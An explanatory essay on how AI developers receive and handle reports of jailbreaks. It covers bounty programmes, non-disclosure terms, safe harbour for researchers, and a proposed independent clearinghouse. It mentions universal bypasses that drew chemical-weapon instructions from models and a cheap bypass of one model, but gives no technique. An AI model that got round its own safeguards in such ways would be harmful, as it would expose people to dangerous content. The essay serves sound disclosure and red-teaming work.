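Developers can't repair open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, so they have to put more of their effort into the work before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal if its refusals fail. AISI assessed this for open-weight models of proteins in October 2026 and found that the filtering was effective and selective, but that someone trying to restore the knowledge might be able to undo it with further training.

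Open-weight models also limit how long a fix to a closed model stays useful. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, a developer that blocks a hacking bypass today keeps a given level of ability away from attackers for perhaps half a year. After that, attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model whose refusals they can remove themselves.

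## Whether researchers have anywhere to report

Telling researchers to report bypasses privately helps only if somebody will receive the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the leading developers for AI Frontiers in August 2026 and concluded that often nobody will. They found that developers who did accept reports usually required researchers to stay silent and graded their findings by a rubric the researchers couldn't see.

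Both authors work with people who search for bypasses. Barton-Cooper has found universal ones in several families of models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers such as OpenAI and for governments. They know the problem first-hand, but they also have a stake in it, because more open and better-paid programmes would benefit people who do this work. The companies' terms support most of what they say about secrecy, but Anthropic and OpenAI have somewhat better reporting routes than the essay suggests.

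### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers that the survey found with a specific route for reporting bypasses. Their strictest programmes concern biology. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants try to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and OpenAI (2026) runs a similar challenge. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber bypasses from anyone, and its May 2026 policy on ordinary security flaws gives an email address for reporting bypasses in general. OpenAI (2026) also has a public safety bounty, but it excludes most bypasses.

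| Route | What it covers | Who can report | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal bypasses, for up to $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Non-disclosure agreement; publication only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber bypasses of Claude Fable 5, without payment | Anyone | No such agreement; publication once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
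| Anthropic's email address | Bypasses and other safety problems | Anyone | No specific terms for bypasses |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal bypasses, for $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Non-disclosure agreement; publication only with consent |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Mainly hijacked agents, leaks and account abuse | The public | No specific terms for bypasses |

In both biology programmes, the company that built the model also judges how serious a finding is. Anthropic makes this judgement at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

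AI Frontiers describes the two paid programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies now mention only biology. A researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent might therefore not qualify for either bounty. That researcher could still email the finding to Anthropic, but this route is fairly minimal. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, without saying when the sender may publish or what legal protection they have.

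The essay's complaint about short testing windows is also partly out of date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes to run all year rather than for a month or two, but Anthropic's biology bounty already did, and OpenAI had made its own continuous on 9 July, when it also raised the reward for a universal bypass from $25,000 to $50,000. The demand is still relevant to other kinds of harm.

Jailbreaks are harder to report to OpenAI. Its public safety bounty excludes them, although the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy. The remedy requirement could rule out some of the worst cases, since a universal bypass may have no discrete remedy. OpenAI also occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, but researchers have to apply.

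OpenAI left bypasses out of the security bounty it launched in 2023, saying that model safety problems weren't discrete bugs, according to TechTarget. The repeated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this is often true. It is a decent reason not to offer a fixed price for every bypass, but a poor reason to refuse reports, because OpenAI used private reports to improve Sol's safeguards.

Software companies usually give a confirmed flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public, searchable list. OpenAI assigns these numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks. Without an equivalent, a customer who hears about a jailbreak has no standard way to look up whether the company has already dealt with it.

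The type of flaw also affects pay. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November the company raised its rewards for security flaws. The new maximum, for exceptional critical findings, is more than three times what it pays for a universal biology bypass.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Those programmes cover conventional flaws, such as one that lets a person into somebody else's account.

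Google told researchers to use the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as offensive or unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report or let the user follow it up. A user can also fill in a legal form explaining why an answer is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that it may not act on the form. Both tools are designed for complaints about a particular answer, and neither has a place for a researcher to explain a technique that works on hundreds of requests.

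SpaceXAI tells people to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal bypass. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

That was a single report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored the report, and so can't judge how long to wait before publishing. Even if the company did fix the problem, its safeguards were still weak in 2026, when FAR.AI developed a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 for $58.

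Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars pointed out in 2024 that a written record that a developer knew about a danger could later help victims prove negligence. Developers do worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, though the company later retreated from that position. This doesn't show that any developer has ignored a report for legal reasons, and the companies that pay for bypasses create the same sort of record whenever they accept one. Emails could also go unanswered because a safety team is understaffed.

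The survey also cites grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices. For risk assessment in summer 2026, the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover much more than reporting. Google got the same grade as Anthropic even though only Anthropic had a programme for bypasses, so the grades are a poor guide to which company is likely to answer a researcher.

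### The reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private. An attacker could use a working biology bypass before the company fixed it, and potential victims could do nothing to protect themselves. Anthropic also forbids participants to reveal its test questions, which indicate what its experts consider dangerous, or details of its classifiers, which could help someone evade them. Paying for reports can also improve security, since a researcher without a legitimate buyer may be tempted to sell a bypass on the black market, a danger Anthropic has raised.

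These reasons are strongest before the developer repairs the bypass. The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty have no end date and also cover repaired bypasses. The company may share or publish whatever participants submit, even though the participants themselves must keep it confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that such agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

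A developer could reply that a repaired bypass is still dangerous, because somebody with the recipe might find a variant that works. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol supports this. That is a reason to keep the recipe secret, but it doesn't justify hiding that a safeguard failed or how long the company took to repair it. Customers and regulators would want this information, and it would help an attacker very little.

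Barton-Cooper and Gleave take roughly this line in proposing narrower agreements, which would protect the recipe but not the whole finding. These agreements would also let researchers tell governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness. The present agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company. Anthropic already accepts the principle of telling every affected company about ordinary flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each of them.

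Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept reports of serious bypasses without demanding permanent silence. AI Frontiers attributes the programme's openness to outside pressure rather than any difference in risk. The timing fits this explanation, because Anthropic announced the programme on 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5. The company needed to show that it took such reports seriously, and at the same time it promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

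There may also be a better reason for a longer embargo in biology, which has fewer defenders who could use a published bypass to find and repair their own weaknesses. People who defend computer networks routinely use published attacks this way, and Anthropic accepts the security community's view that responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This difference would not necessarily justify a permanent embargo.

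Secrecy may also discourage some researchers from reporting. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that a participant whose report the company rejected would have no recourse. One commenter interested in the area called signing the non-disclosure agreement "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many capable researchers stayed away, but one who refuses to sign and finds a bypass anyway may well post it on social media.

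### Legal risk and safe harbour

A researcher who tests a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. The developer can close the researcher's account and might also sue. Accepted participants in a bounty have permission to test, and Anthropic gives them free access to a model for this purpose. Everyone else needs a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith.

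Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under its security policy. Researchers must avoid harming users, exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists, and not demand payment as a condition of disclosing it. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has met these conditions. The policy puts bypasses outside the bounty's scope but invites people to report them to it by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who does. The promise covers lawsuits but doesn't mention account bans.

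In the same policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose flaws, but it asks them to reveal nothing, including that a flaw exists, until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a slow company could delay publication indefinitely under terms that appear to support it.

OpenAI has been more explicit about model research in the past. In a 2024 version of its bounty terms, it did not pay for reports about model behaviour, which it directed to a separate form, but it extended its safe harbour to research on such problems. A company can evidently give bypass researchers legal protection without paying for every bypass.

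Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers should promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. The second promise is important because a ban can end a project without a lawsuit. It is also harder to keep, since a developer watching an account can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who will claim to be one if caught. The paper suggests that trusted outsiders, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, and that researchers should be able to appeal suspensions.

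*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a wider scope, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every developer it affects. A safe harbour from one company wouldn't be enough for someone who tests the same technique on five companies' models.

US copyright law offers researchers limited help. It generally forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but exempts good-faith security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for research on generative AI. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks. Even with that exemption, a company could still have closed a researcher's account.

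The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. The companies may not normally delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

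The code is voluntary, and it protects outside evaluators who get access under its terms, so a stranger with an ordinary chatbot account may not qualify. Companies can also extend the delay in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a serious risk. A developer would probably use this exception for a biology bypass, but it would have to justify doing so, whereas under the bounties the researcher has to ask for permission.

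Voluntary promises have a mixed record here. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that Anthropic and several other companies had pledged to the White House to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. Anthropic's bounty paid up to $15,000 at the time, less than half of today's maximum.

### A clearinghouse for bypasses

Even if every developer opened a good channel, a researcher whose bypass worked on several models would have to report it to each company and might get several different severity ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose in AI Frontiers that an independent organisation should do four things:

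1. **Accept reports.** It would take them from users and researchers all year, after checking who the senders were.
2. **Grade them.** It would use one rubric for all developers, written with their input, and ask outside specialists to check the most serious findings.
3. **Coordinate repairs and publication.** It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo of limited length. It could also host shared data for training classifiers.
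4. **Reward and publish.** After the embargo it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund provided by developers. It would also publish figures on how common and serious bypasses are, and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

The figures on repair times would be especially useful, because without them a researcher choosing the length of an embargo has to guess how long a private repair will take.

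The proposal also has risks. A collection of working bypasses for every leading model would tempt thieves, who have already taken unpublished papers from HotCRP. Money from developers could make the clearinghouse reluctant to rate them badly. Telling governments immediately might discourage companies from joining, since the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of hearing about one bypass. The clearinghouse could reduce the first risk by destroying bypasses that nobody needs any longer, but the other two would depend on how much developers trusted the clearinghouse and how much control they had over it.

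Nobody has built the full clearinghouse, but parts of it exist. In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws into the process already used by CERT/CC, the long-standing coordinator for software flaws. This could save researchers from finding the right contact at every company. FLARE-AI can't make a developer respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part.

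The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement lets member companies warn each other about bypasses and compare fixes, so a report to one company could help protect another's users. But the agreement doesn't give outside researchers a place to report or set a date for publication.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities across several agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part and to notify officials of significant bypasses. This arrangement passes information from the company to the government, but a researcher whom the company has ignored would need a way to report that doesn't depend on the company.

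CERT/CC has coordinated repairs of ordinary software flaws for decades, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a bypass report made through FLARE-AI or the Forum's agreement that led to a repair. The best-documented repairs came from direct contact. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about their bypass of Claude Fable 5, and UK AISI reported its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI during tests the two had arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they too have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, which a researcher without such contacts can't do.
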